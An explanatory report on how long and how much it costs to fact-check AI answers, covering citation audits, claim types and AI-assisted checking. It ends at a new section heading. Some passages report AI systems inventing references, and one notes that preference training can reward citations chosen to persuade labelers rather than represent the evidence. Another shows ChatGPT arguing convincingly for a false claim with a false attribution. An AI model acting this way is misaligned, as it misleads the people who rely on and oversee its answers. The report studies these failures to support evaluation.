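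In law, some researchers pay specialists to write the correct answer before any AI system attempts the question. The 15 practising attorneys behind *Legal Research Bench* (2026) spent about four hours on each item, which covered writing the question, reference answer, source list and grading guide, and a review by another attorney. For *LexAgentHallu* (2026), two experts spent 170 to 250 hours labelling the errors of legal AI agents, and had to produce the correct labels from scratch where none existed. Developers can reuse a reference answer, so if they test 20 systems on a question that took four hours to prepare, the preparation averages 12 minutes per system, plus grading time. A user with a new legal question has no reference answer and has to pay for all the research.

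## Checking a claim against its cited source

Checkers spend much of a full check finding evidence. An AI answer with citations already includes some evidence, so the usual way to save time is a source check, in which the checker decides whether the cited page supports the claim but not whether the page is right.

### Why WebGPT and GopherCite quoted their evidence

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web, copied extracts from pages and cited them in its answers. Labelers compared pairs of answers, and the developers trained the model on the labelers' preferences. With the extracts, labelers didn't have to do their own research, which the developers considered difficult and subjective. The developers argued that it's easier to write clear rules for judging whether sources support a claim than for judging whether the claim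 is true, so labelers should agree more often when they judge support.

The procedure asked labelers to read the references, rate how trustworthy they were, and mark how well they supported each claim. Comparing two answers took about ten minutes on average, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This average is a poor measure of the time needed to check one claim, because labelers also judged usefulness and coherence, and for most of the project they could usually skip marking individual claims.

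DeepMind's GopherCite gave raters even less to read. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), the model backed each answer with a single quotation, which software forced to match the page word for word. Raters saw the page's title and the quotation but no web address. They were told not to search, and to mark an answer as supported only if the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true. On a filtered set of short factual questions, raters judged 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported.

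A rater can judge a quoted paragraph much faster than a linked page, but can't tell from the paragraph alone whether the next one contradicts it.

### The steps, from cheapest to most expensive

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the reference exist? | Software, by looking it up in a database |
| Does the link open? | Software, by requesting the page |
| Does the page discuss the subject? | Software in most cases, or a person at a glance |
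| Does the page support the whole claim? | A person who reads the passage, or a language model that makes some mistakes |

It makes sense to work down the list, because there is no point in reading a page closely if it's about something else. If an early step fails, this citation can't confirm the claim, but the claim may still be true.

A cited link may not open when someone checks it. In *L-MARS* (2025), a study of a legal AI system, a person retried 65 links that software had already tried. Fifteen opened only for the software, and ten opened only for the person. The sample deliberately included many links that the software had labelled unreachable, so these numbers don't give a failure rate for links in general. Because access can differ between checks, an auditor should save a copy of each page when the AI system cites it.

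The last step takes the most work because a page may support only part of a claim. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that, among people with two copies of a certain gene variant, 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women have a documented disease caused by iron overload. A page that gave only the figure for men would pass every step but the last.

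Language models can now do a fair share of this reading. *GANDR* (2026) compared an AI citation checker with two law-trained annotators on 148 statements from legal answers. The checker flagged 87.5% of the statements the annotators found fault with, and about one in five of its flags was unnecessary. The 87.5% is an upper limit, because the annotators saw only the statements the checker had extracted and couldn't find faults in any it had dropped.

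### Invented references

A language model without web access writes references as it writes everything else, by producing plausible text. When Wu and colleagues asked such models for sources in January 2024, only 40% to 70% of the links they gave worked. The researchers then looked up a sample of the dead links in the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, to see whether the pages had ever existed. The archive had copies of at most 6.5% of each model's sampled links, so the models had probably invented most of them. GPT-4 with web search didn't have this problem.

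Later figures also depend heavily on how the researchers ran the test. PsyPost reported on a medical audit of 250 prompts in which no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. According to The New Daily (2026), the researchers used free versions from February 2025 and wrote prompts meant to push the chatbots towards misleading answers. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of ten topics in neurocritical care, tested models without search and states that this setup doesn't reflect optimized use. It also reports that repeating a prompt can produce different references, so an auditor has to keep the original answer.

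Invented references have also turned up in court filings and scientific papers, where they can do real damage, but they are easy to expose. A court decision has a case name, a court and a date, and most recent papers have a permanent identifier. Software can look up a whole reference list in seconds and pass any unmatched entries to a person, who needs to check them because databases have gaps and people mistype real references. The software should also compare the title, authors and year, since an invented paper can carry a real paper's identifier.

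Confirming that a source exists doesn't show that it supports the claim. If a brief cites a real decision for a rule that the court never laid down, a database will confirm the citation, and only someone who reads the decision will find the error. An invented source can also come with a link to a page that does contain the information. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological disease, had two reviewers check every citation and included a category for such cases. An audit should therefore record whether a source exists separately from whether it supports the claim. As more AI systems search before they answer, invented references should make up a smaller share of citation errors, and errors that can be found only by reading the source should make up a larger share.

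### How often cited pages support the claims

In the best-known human audit, from early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines and had 34 crowdworkers judge the answers (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). They measured citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence. A four-sentence answer whose only citation fully supports one sentence has 100% precision but 25% recall.

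Recall averaged 51.5%, ranging from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity, and precision averaged 74.5%. All four systems are long out of date, but the audit is still a useful model because people made every judgment.

The search engines with more accurate citations also tended to get lower ratings for usefulness. Four systems are too few to establish a general pattern, but one answer shows how this can happen. Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, and it copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources. Its citations were accurate, but the answer was of little use.

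Recent audits mostly use a language model to judge the citations and have people check a sample of its verdicts. Wu and colleagues had three doctors judge 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, which was higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another. The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to 58,000 pairs. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support. The scoring in the 2024 version was lenient, because a statement passed if any page cited in the answer supported it.

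*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers 98,020 claims from 7,491 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Software classified each claim by whether the cited pages supported it literally ("clear"), supported it only by inference ("vague"), contradicted each other about it, contradicted the claim itself, or did not address it. People rechecked 100 of the software's verdicts and agreed with 98. The software was 95% accurate on the clear and vague classes and made no errors on the other three, which came to 95.6% accuracy when weighted by how common each class was. These figures imply that about 88% of the claims were clear or vague and about 12% had one of the three more serious problems.

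That estimate depends on a small sample of 100 verdicts that people checked, which seems to have included 20 from each class. Even if all 20 verdicts in a class were correct, the error rate for that class could still be as high as about 14%. Both errors they found favored the AI summary, so the true share of problems may be somewhat higher than 12%.

Deep research agents do worse on hard questions. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 100 questions. The researchers chose 75 because two other agents had made many errors on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. Another 7% to 21% cited the wrong page, although the agent had retrieved one that supported the claim. Both kinds of claim fail a source check, but a claim with a misplaced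 citation may well be true and needs only a better reference.

| Systems | Result | Main judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI search engines, 2023 (Liu and colleagues) | 51.5% of sentences fully supported | Crowdworkers |
| GPT-4o with web search, medical questions (Wu and colleagues) | About 70% of statements supported | Language model |
| Google AI Overviews (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*) | About 88% of claims supported, some only by inference | Software |
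| Six deep research agents, hard questions (Zhan and colleagues) | 68% to 78% of claims supported and correctly attributed | Software |

The audits used different questions and different standards of support, so the table doesn't show whether citations have improved since 2023. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents, found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the system.

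### The price of a source check

Liu and colleagues paid $1.00 for each judgment of an answer with citations, which took about four minutes, including rating the answer's fluency and usefulness. The four search engines gave roughly 5,500 answers, so judging each one once took at most about 365 hours.

Checks go much faster when someone has already collected the pages. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, two annotators with fact-checking experience each reviewed about 8,800 small units, including planned search steps as well as claims. They spent 10 to 20 seconds on each unit, or roughly 37 hours per person. At that pace, the 364 claims in an average deep research report would take one to two hours, compared with about 150 hours for a full check at the DeepFact specialists' pace.

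The comparison somewhat exaggerates the saving, because the specialists checked larger and harder units. One person can still check the sources of an entire report in an afternoon, while a full check would take longer.

### What a source check misses

Liu and colleagues note that they measured whether readers could verify the answers, not whether the answers were true. The two can differ widely. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters who saw the quotations found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. Other raters judged the same answers without the quotations, against a list of known correct and incorrect answers, and found only 22.2% both true and informative.

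When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. A strict checker would reject this because the page describes a slogan, not an effect of the drink. The raters' comments suggest they knew the answer wasn't literally true, so part of the gap comes from their leniency. The questions were also unusually tricky. But requiring a quotation pushed the system towards such answers too, because people rarely publish pages saying that Red Bull doesn't make you grow wings.

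Even a strict source check skips uncited claims. It can also pass a wrong claim because, as Huang and colleagues argue in *DeepFact*, the cited source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. For example, an answer that accurately cites an old guideline for a drug dose would pass the check even if doctors have since lowered the dose.

Selective citation is harder to notice because every citation can be accurate. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study without mentioning several others that failed to replicate it. *DeepTRACE* found that deep research agents could cite thoroughly and still give very one-sided answers to debate questions. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training procedure can encourage selective citation, because it rewards a model for choosing references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the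 evidence. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

Some of these gaps take little work to narrow. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, recommends also asking whether a source is adequate for the user's purpose, given its date, study design and the institution behind it. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) records whether the source supporting each statement is credible. An auditor can rate a website once and apply the rating to every claim that cites it. WebGPT's labelers also rated sources, and on TruthfulQA 54% of its answers were true and informative, more than twice GopherCite's share. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the ratings may explain only part of the difference.

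### A claim that passes the source check and fails the full check

When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. It quoted a page of strawberry trivia that makes the same claim in almost the same words. The raters marked the answer as supported but implausible, presumably because it doesn't explain anything.

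A full check means looking beyond the trivia page. In a botany reference, the checker will find that each speck on a strawberry is a tiny dry fruit with the seed inside it, and that the red flesh is the swollen base of the flower. Strictly speaking, the seeds aren't on the outside. A checker might find this pedantic and accept the everyday meaning, in which the specks are the seeds. The claim is still false, because the mock strawberry, a different plant, has the same specks on its surface. The cashew also grows outside the fleshy part that people call the cashew apple.

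The source check takes a few seconds once the quotation is on the screen. The full check takes at least one more well-chosen search. Pasting the claim into a search engine may only turn up more trivia pages, while searching for other fruits with seeds on the outside is more likely to turn up the counterexample.

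## Which kinds of claim resist cheap checking

The effort needed to check a claim depends on the kind of claim, and often on whether it is true. One well-chosen search was enough to refute the claim that strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. If the claim had been true, no single search could have confirmed it, because the checker would have had to consider every other fruit.

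Before they start, fact-checkers consider how hard a claim will be to check. Cazzamatta (2025) interviewed 40 of them for *The truth game* and distinguishes checkability, whether evidence could settle the claim, from verifiability, whether the necessary data and resources are available. For example, the sum in a confidential legal settlement is checkable, but hardly anyone can verify it.

Scattered evidence makes a check slower. Comparing an American health commissioner's salary with those of the governor, the vice president and Dr Anthony Fauci takes four lookups. Evidence also changes, so a claim that Israel has vaccinated half its population can be false one week and true the next. Technical evidence is slow to read even when it's all in one paper. Ma points out that a scientific paper's main claim may appear in slightly different forms in the abstract, results and conclusion, with the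 evidence in an appendix. A limitation may also appear in one paragraph but not beside the conclusions it weakens.

### AVeriTeC's claim types and verdicts

The salary and vaccination examples come from AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, had paid annotators sort the claims by type:

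| Type | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event or property | 61% | Someone attended a particular university |
| Numerical | 30% | Nigeria has 21 million unemployed young people |
| Causal | 12% | The Suez blockage raised the price of oil |
| Quotation | 10% | Boris Johnson told journalists that his favourite colour is red |
| Position | 7% | Edward Heath opposed privatisation |

A claim can belong to several types, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The collection leaves out predictions and opinions. Its shares reflect what journalists choose to check, and an ordinary AI answer probably contains more plain facts and fewer quotations.

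Annotators marked 58% of the claims "refuted", 27% "supported" and 8% "not enough evidence". They marked the remaining 6.5% "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers claims on which sources disagree and true claims that mislead by leaving something out. The shares of these last two labels would probably be higher in a random sample, because journalists have little reason to publish an article about a claim they couldn't settle. The researchers also dropped any claim on which annotators still disagreed after a second attempt.

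The annotators broke each claim into an average of 2.6 questions and answered them from web pages. One claim was that the US had the world's largest percentage of immigrants in 2017, close to its own historical high. Good questions for this claim include how many immigrants lived in the US in 2017 and what the country's population was that year. The guidelines ruled out questions that only repeat the claim, such as "Is it true that the US has the largest percentage?"

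Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose this method partly because the annotators weren't trained journalists, and questions turned a professional's reasoning into steps they could follow. It also let a second annotator test the evidence by giving a separate verdict based only on the questions and answers. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, which happened for about 27% of the claims in the final collection. The annotators' questions were also useful for finding evidence. For 20 claims, Google searches using the claim and machine-written questions found useful evidence for nine, while the annotators' questions would have found it for 16.

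A second set of annotators repeated the work on 100 claims and reached a kappa of 0.619. Kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. This version defines chance as picking one of the four labels at random, so they agreed on about 71% of the claims.

The researchers give no average time per claim. Annotators could stop and give a verdict if they hadn't found enough evidence after ten minutes. They received €40,835 in total, or about €9 per claim. At an assumed €15 an hour, that would pay for 36 minutes of work, split among up to five people. A new claim would take longer, because these annotators started with a finished fact-check that linked to most of the evidence.

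### Names, dates and quotations

Any careful reader can check a name or a date quickly, because one reliable page is usually enough. The freelancers who scored ChatGPT's biographies took 17 to 28 seconds per fact using Wikipedia. In the experiment by Wineburg and McGrew, people searching the open web took about two minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit.

Genuine quotations are nearly as easy to check, since the checker only has to find the speech or interview. An invented quotation never turns up, so the checker has to decide when to stop looking. Schlichtkrull and colleagues told annotators to record that they could find neither the quotation nor a paraphrase of it, and that they could find other remarks by the same person, preferably on the same topic. If possible, annotators also had to check whether someone else had said it. If the checker finds the person's other remarks but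 not the quotation or a paraphrase, the quotation can reasonably count as refuted. But if the checker can't find anything the person ever said, the verdict should be "not enough evidence".

Claims about what someone believed take longer to check than claims about what they said. A checker could look up Edward Heath's view of privatisation in his party's 1970 manifesto, but his government also nationalised part of Rolls-Royce. The guidelines recommend asking about both.

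### Statistics that depend on definitions and periods

In *TSVer*, Strong and Vlachos (2025) matched 304 real claims to 400 sets of yearly figures from Our World in Data, a website that compiles statistics. They left out claims that a simple lookup would settle.

To check a claim that Boris Johnson made in 2021 about Britain's greenhouse gas emissions and economic growth since 1990, the checker first has to choose the right figures. Total emissions, emissions per person and cumulative emissions are different measures. The usual national figures for carbon dioxide count the emissions from imported steel in the country that made it, and leave out international flights and shipping. A country can therefore cut its official emissions by importing steel it used to make.

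Next, the checker has to choose the dates. The figures from 1990 to 2019 supported Johnson's claim. The original fact-check objected that these were out of date because they missed the effect of the pandemic in 2020. Someone else could read the same table just as correctly and argue that a pandemic year is a poor guide to a thirty-year trend.

Annotators agreed on the verdicts for about 83% of claims (a kappa of 0.77). But they were given figures and date ranges that other annotators had chosen, along with ready-made averages and trends, so their agreement is weak evidence about the harder part of the task, which is choosing the data. AI models had to choose for themselves. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 28 out of 100 for matching the annotators' choice of figures and dates, though some of its other choices may have been reasonable. It gave the right verdict on 64% of the claims,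 and GPT-5.2 on 63%. Marking every claim "refuted" would have scored only about 10 points lower, since 54% of the claims were refuted. Newer models have replaced both and probably do better.

The best way to save time on such claims is for the AI's answer to include the definition, period and source behind the figure. The checker can then confirm the figure quickly and spend the remaining time judging whether those choices were fair.

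### Comparisons and superlatives

Checking a comparison requires the same measure for everything compared. For a claim about drinking in South Africa, one AVeriTeC annotator found that the country ranked ninth of 53 African countries in 2016, and another found that the average person drank 7.1 litres of alcohol. The second finding is useful only alongside figures for other countries, so a reliable ranking can save dozens of lookups.

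Checking a superlative often takes two steps. To check whether Japan's fastest train has a top speed of 400 km/h, the checker first has to find out which train is the fastest. In the guidelines, that train is the ALFA-X. But the ALFA-X is a test train, and a checker who takes "fastest" to mean the fastest in passenger service will look up a different train and get a different speed.

Claims that use "only", "first" or "never" are easy to refute but hard to confirm. Schlichtkrull and colleagues mention a claim that Poland has had no terror attacks, which the attacks after 2015 immediately refute. They also discuss a claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. Even if an annotator found no earlier curfew, the records of one might not be online, so the correct label was "not enough evidence".

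If most of an AI system's superlatives are true, most of them will take a long time to check. A checker with limited time can spend a few minutes looking for a counterexample and, if none turns up, mark the claim inconclusive, as long as nobody later counts that verdict as an error.

### Claims that something never happened or does not exist

Failing to find something is evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it if it did. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a study of how language models handle missing information, treats absence as a "no" only when the evidence is complete for the exact question. A full list of a company's directors in 2024 can show that someone wasn't a director that year, but not that they never were.

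The checker therefore has to do more than search:

1. Work out where a record would be if the thing existed.
2. Find out whether those records are complete for the right place and period.
3. Test the search on something similar that certainly exists.
4. Search for the thing itself, under other names and spellings too.

Three examples from AVeriTeC's guidelines show how much the second step matters. Annotators could refute a claim that the singer Shakira is Canadian, because so much is known about her life that a connection to Canada would have appeared. To check a false claim that India's central bank had banned one banknote and introduced another, an annotator first established that the bank posts all such announcements on its website, then looked there. But annotators could not refute a claim that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus.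 The government didn't use its standard channels to make announcements in English, so they could have missed an announcement in another language.

When a librarian looks for a book or article that an AI system may have invented, its absence from one catalogue is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The librarian has to search the catalogues that should cover that country, period and type of publication, and may need to search several if the work has an obscure publisher or no date. Papers with permanent identifiers are much easier to rule out.

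Checkers differ on whether to call a claim false when they find no evidence for it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia entries that a language model writes from its own knowledge, bars its AI judge from marking a claim "refuted" just because the evidence doesn't mention it. Without this rule, gaps in the evidence would count as errors by the model. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) likewise treats the truth of a claim and the sufficiency of the evidence as separate questions. Many fact-checking organisations, however, rate a claim false when nothing supports it, and AVeriTeC's annotators had to change such verdicts to "not enough evidence".

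A checker can also give up too easily. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested an AI checker on AVeriTeC claims and found that it answered "not enough information" for 30 of them. Only six of the 30 had that label in the dataset, while 19 were labelled "refuted". Across three collections, the checker was wrong on 62 claims that could be settled with evidence, and it had that evidence for 56 of them. Much of the difficulty was in drawing the right inference from the evidence rather than finding it. AVeriTeC allows a "refuted" verdict based on missing evidence if that evidence would almost certainly have turned up had the claim been true. This suits a full human check better than LLMpedia's blanket ban on such verdicts, but it requires a checker who knows what records exist.

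### Causal claims

Anyone can look up whether a ship blocked the Suez Canal and whether the price of oil rose, but those facts don't establish that the blockage caused the rise. Schlichtkrull and colleagues told annotators to judge the causal connection, not the two events.

It still helps to check first that the events happened, because if the effect didn't happen, there is no cause to look for. The claim about Poland came from a Full Fact article on whether the country's migration policy explained its lack of terror attacks. A checker who finds the attacks that took place after 2015 can reject that claim without researching migration. If both events did happen, the checker has to ask whether the supposed cause came first, what else changed at the time, and what happened in similar places without it. Often the only practical approach is to find a study or an expert that has already compared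 the explanations. For about 30% of the claims in AVeriTeC, the professional fact-checkers had contacted experts or people involved in the story.

A causal claim can also leave out the step that would make it checkable. One example from the earlier literature is the claim that Covid-19 vaccines may kill sharks. Searching for the vaccines' effects on sharks will turn up nothing useful. The claim rested on the idea that manufacturers need a chemical extracted from sharks, and a checker who knows this can investigate the chemical's supply. When an AI answer is split into atomic claims, each causal claim should therefore keep its explanation.

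### What a body of research shows

A claim about a body of research takes more work to check than a claim about one study. A checker can verify "A 2024 study found that the drug reduced pain" by reading that study. "Research shows that the drug reduces pain" also depends on every other study of the question, so citing a single positive study can't support it.

The thorough way to check the second claim is a systematic review. Reviewers search several databases, remove duplicates, screen titles and abstracts, read the promising papers in full, extract the data and combine the results. According to *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a 2017 analysis of 195 reviews found they took an average of 67 weeks to write and publish. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* adds that the reviews had five authors on average, and cites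 another source for a cost of about $140,000 per review. At an assumed $70 an hour, that would pay for 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work.

Other measurements give different lengths but none is short:

| What researchers measured | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start to submission, reviews of animal studies | Median 11.5 months | *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* |
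| Start to publication, the same reviews | Median 16.2 months | The same study |
| Protocol to publication, reviews by the health organisation Cochrane | Median 2.4 years | *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* |
| Librarians' own tasks in one review | Average 26.9 hours, median 18.5 | *It takes longer than you think* |
| Three tasks in one medical review | About 84 hours | *Human researchers are superior to large language models* |

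The first three rows show calendar time, which includes waiting for colleagues and journals, and the last two show working time. The librarians reported their hours in a survey, and people tend to misjudge how long they work. The animal-study reviews took 69% longer than the 6.8 months their teams had expected.

AI has shortened parts of this work. *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* found that AI cut the time by more than half in 17 of 25 studies, most of them on abstract screening. But *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency* compared whole reviews and found no statistically significant difference in resources or completion time. The tools in that comparison didn't help with later stages such as analysis and writing, where newer language models may save more.

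In practice, the checker compares the claim with the conclusion of a recent review, because nobody will commission a new systematic review to check one sentence of a chatbot's answer. This is quick when a good review exists, though the checker still has to make sure that it covers the same treatment, population and outcome. When there is no review, a specialist can read a few important papers and give a provisional verdict. The specialists in DeepFact averaged 25 minutes per claim, which is enough for a provisional verdict but far too little to establish what a whole literature shows.

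### Ambiguous claims

More evidence doesn't help when people disagree about what a claim means. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, using a dataset now called AmbiFC. They turned yes-or-no questions from search engine users into nearly 11,000 claims and had crowdworkers check them against Wikipedia pages.

One claim was that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. The relevant passage lists them as separate varieties whose only difference is some added sweet basil. A cook choosing how spicy to make dinner would call them the same, but someone allergic to basil would not.

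In other cases, the claim didn't specify a place or date. For example, a legal drinking age of 18 is correct for the UK but wrong for the US. For about 15% of the claims, at least one section of the Wikipedia page supported the claim and another refuted it.

Crowdworkers read quickly, taking a median of 23 seconds per paragraph on pages supplied to them. Claims had nearly six sections to read on average, each about two paragraphs long, so one person could read all the sections for a claim in roughly four and a half minutes. But agreement between crowdworkers was low, with a kappa of 0.361 overall and 0.522 for the opening sections of pages. Disagreements over whether a section settled the claim were roughly five times as common as disagreements over whether it supported or refuted the claim.

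Song and colleagues found similar causes when they examined nine disagreements among the people who tested VeriScore. In some, a checker misread a name or missed an indirect connection. In others, the checkers disagreed about whether evidence that something "could" happen supported a claim that it "can".

The remedy that takes the least effort is to decide what the claim means before searching. If the user's question makes one reading clear, the checker can use that one. Otherwise, the checker can give a verdict for each reading or mark the claim as too vague. AVeriTeC added a "too vague" label for its final round of checks and gives the claim that Ohio is the best state as an example.

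### Private and unpublished facts

Ordinary checkers can't see the evidence for claims about a company's unpublished sales figures, a patient's diagnosis or a minister's remarks in a closed meeting. They can look for court filings, official registers and leaked documents, and can ask the people involved. A journalist may get an answer this way after several days, but someone auditing AI answers at scale usually can't wait that long and may have no right to the information anyway.

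Settling a claim that rests on private evidence takes a lot of work, but a checker who recognises the problem can mark the claim inconclusive in a minute or two. One who doesn't may search for an hour. A time limit like AVeriTeC's ten minutes prevents the worst of this waste. The checker should still ask how the AI system could have known. If a chatbot without access to private records states an exact figure and cites nothing, there is good reason not to rely on the figure, though this doesn't prove it false.

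### Predictions, and the dispute over what can be fact-checked

Predictions, such as that the price of oil will rise next year, can't be verified with present evidence. AVeriTeC excludes them, but professional fact-checkers have sometimes rated them. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected to this and to rating a statement that contains several facts as though it contained only one. They argued that both practices treat political facts as beyond interpretation, so that anyone who disagrees with the fact-checker appears to be lying.

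Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that some of their examples came from organisations that didn't check facts regularly or consistently. She presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent, and argued that fact-checking remains important as long as clear deception continues.

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. He also complained that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future, and had overlooked that claims about the causes of political, social and economic events are contestable.

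Uscinski is right that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, and his case against rating predictions is strong. But his argument about causes goes too far if it means that nobody can check any causal claim. A randomised trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure. No comparable test can show why a party lost an election, so a checker can at most report which explanations have evidence behind them. Suomalainen, Nykanen and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-checking in journalism*, count causal relations among three deep-rooted challenges for the profession, but they treat them as something to resolve.

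Combined statements are simpler to deal with, because a checker can divide them into separate claims first. Dividing them also makes many predictions partly checkable. If an AI answer gives a bank's forecast that oil will reach a certain price, a checker can use the source to establish whether the bank published the forecast, when it did so and what conditions it attached. The checker has to wait to find out whether oil reaches that price. But if the answer presents the forecast as a certainty, the checker can mark that as a misrepresentation of the bank without knowing next year's oil price.

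### Omission and misleading emphasis

Some of the errors that take the most work to catch lie in what a claim leaves out. AVeriTeC's guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election", where Alice has only ever run unopposed. In another example, someone complains about the rising price of ice cream but has looked only at vanilla, and the other flavours cost the same as before. A checker who looks up only the price of vanilla will see that it did rise and find nothing wrong.

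Emphasis can mislead in the same way, for example when an answer describes a medicine's benefits for nine sentences before mentioning a serious side effect.

To catch a misleading omission, the checker has to judge whether the missing fact would change what a reasonable reader concludes. Following the answer's citations won't reveal the omission, because they lead only to what the answer included. Looking for any fact that points the other way isn't enough either. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built an early automatic system that did roughly this, using evidence that people had gathered. Only 10% of its "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" verdicts were right, often because it mistook harmless background for a contradiction.

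A specialist can prepare for this by listing what a fair answer should include before reading the AI's version. The list for Alice would include who ran against her, and the list for a medicine would include how common its serious side effects are. The list takes time to write, but the specialist can reuse it for other answers to the same question.

### Likely cost by type

In the table below, "measured" means that researchers timed the check, though sometimes under easier conditions than a real audit. Entries marked "judgement" are rough estimates of how long one person would take to do a full check.

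| Type | Evidence required | Suitable checker | Likely cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name or date | One reliable page | Any careful reader | 17 to 28 seconds with the page open; about 2 minutes with a search | Measured (Min and colleagues; Wineburg and McGrew) |
| Quotation | The original speech, interview or text | Any careful reader | A few minutes if genuine; up to an hour if invented | Judgement |
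| Statistic | The right figures, definition and dates | Someone used to working with data | 10 to 30 minutes | Judgement |
| Comparison or superlative | The same measure for every rival, or one counterexample | Someone used to working with data | Minutes to refute; an hour or more to confirm | Judgement |
| Never happened or does not exist | Records complete for the exact question, or one counterexample | Someone who knows the relevant records | Minutes to refute; hours to confirm | Judgement |
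| Causal | Evidence that rules out other explanations | Subject specialist | 30 minutes to several hours | Judgement |
| What research shows, provisional verdict | A recent review or the most important papers | Subject specialist | About 25 minutes | Measured for specialist claims of all types (DeepFact) |
| What research shows, new systematic review | All the relevant studies | A team of about five | About 67 weeks of calendar time | Measured (*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*) |
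| Ambiguous | A decision on the meaning, then evidence for each reading | Any careful reader with a written rule | About 4.5 minutes of reading with the page supplied | Calculated from measured times (Thorne and colleagues) |
| Private or unpublished | A document or a person with direct knowledge | Journalist or someone with access | 1 to 10 minutes to mark inconclusive; days to settle | Judgement |
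| Prediction | The forecast and its stated reasons; later, the outcome | Any careful reader for the forecast | A few minutes now; the outcome has to wait | Judgement |
| Omission or emphasis | Knowledge of what a fair answer would include | Subject specialist | 30 minutes or more per answer | Judgement |

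## Using AI to reduce the human time per check

AI can do much of the searching and reading in a full check more cheaply than people can. It can find the evidence and leave the judgment to a person. It can also give a verdict with an explanation, so that the person only has to agree or disagree. Or it can decide the claims it is confident about and pass on the rest. The first two approaches are meant to shorten each check, while the third reduces the number of checks people do.

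### Explanations against evidence

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people an explanation of a claim with showing them the evidence. Eighty online workers, split into five groups, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other online workers had written the claims from Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to judge. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked by a search program, and a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, which had been given the same paragraphs.

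People took 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with the explanation, and their overall accuracy was about the same. The difference appears when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right:

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
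| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | About 77% | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | About 69% | 73% | 56% |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the other columns and ChatGPT's own accuracy of 78%.)

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who saw only the claim. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more care. This over-reliance doesn't show up in the overall accuracy.

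Adding the paragraphs to the explanation raised the time to 2.7 minutes, with no significant gain over the paragraphs alone. Giving people an explanation for each side reduced over-reliance, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT had been right. ChatGPT could argue too convincingly for the wrong side. For example, Joe Torre ranked fifth among baseball managers for career wins, but when asked to support the false claim that he ranks third, ChatGPT repeated it and credited Wikipedia.

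People shown explanations were 8 percentage points more accurate than people shown paragraphs when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations therefore give higher overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would be about 84% accurate with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. But with explanations they would still accept about two-thirds of the AI's mistakes, and the person is there to catch those mistakes.

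### Newer studies of over-reliance

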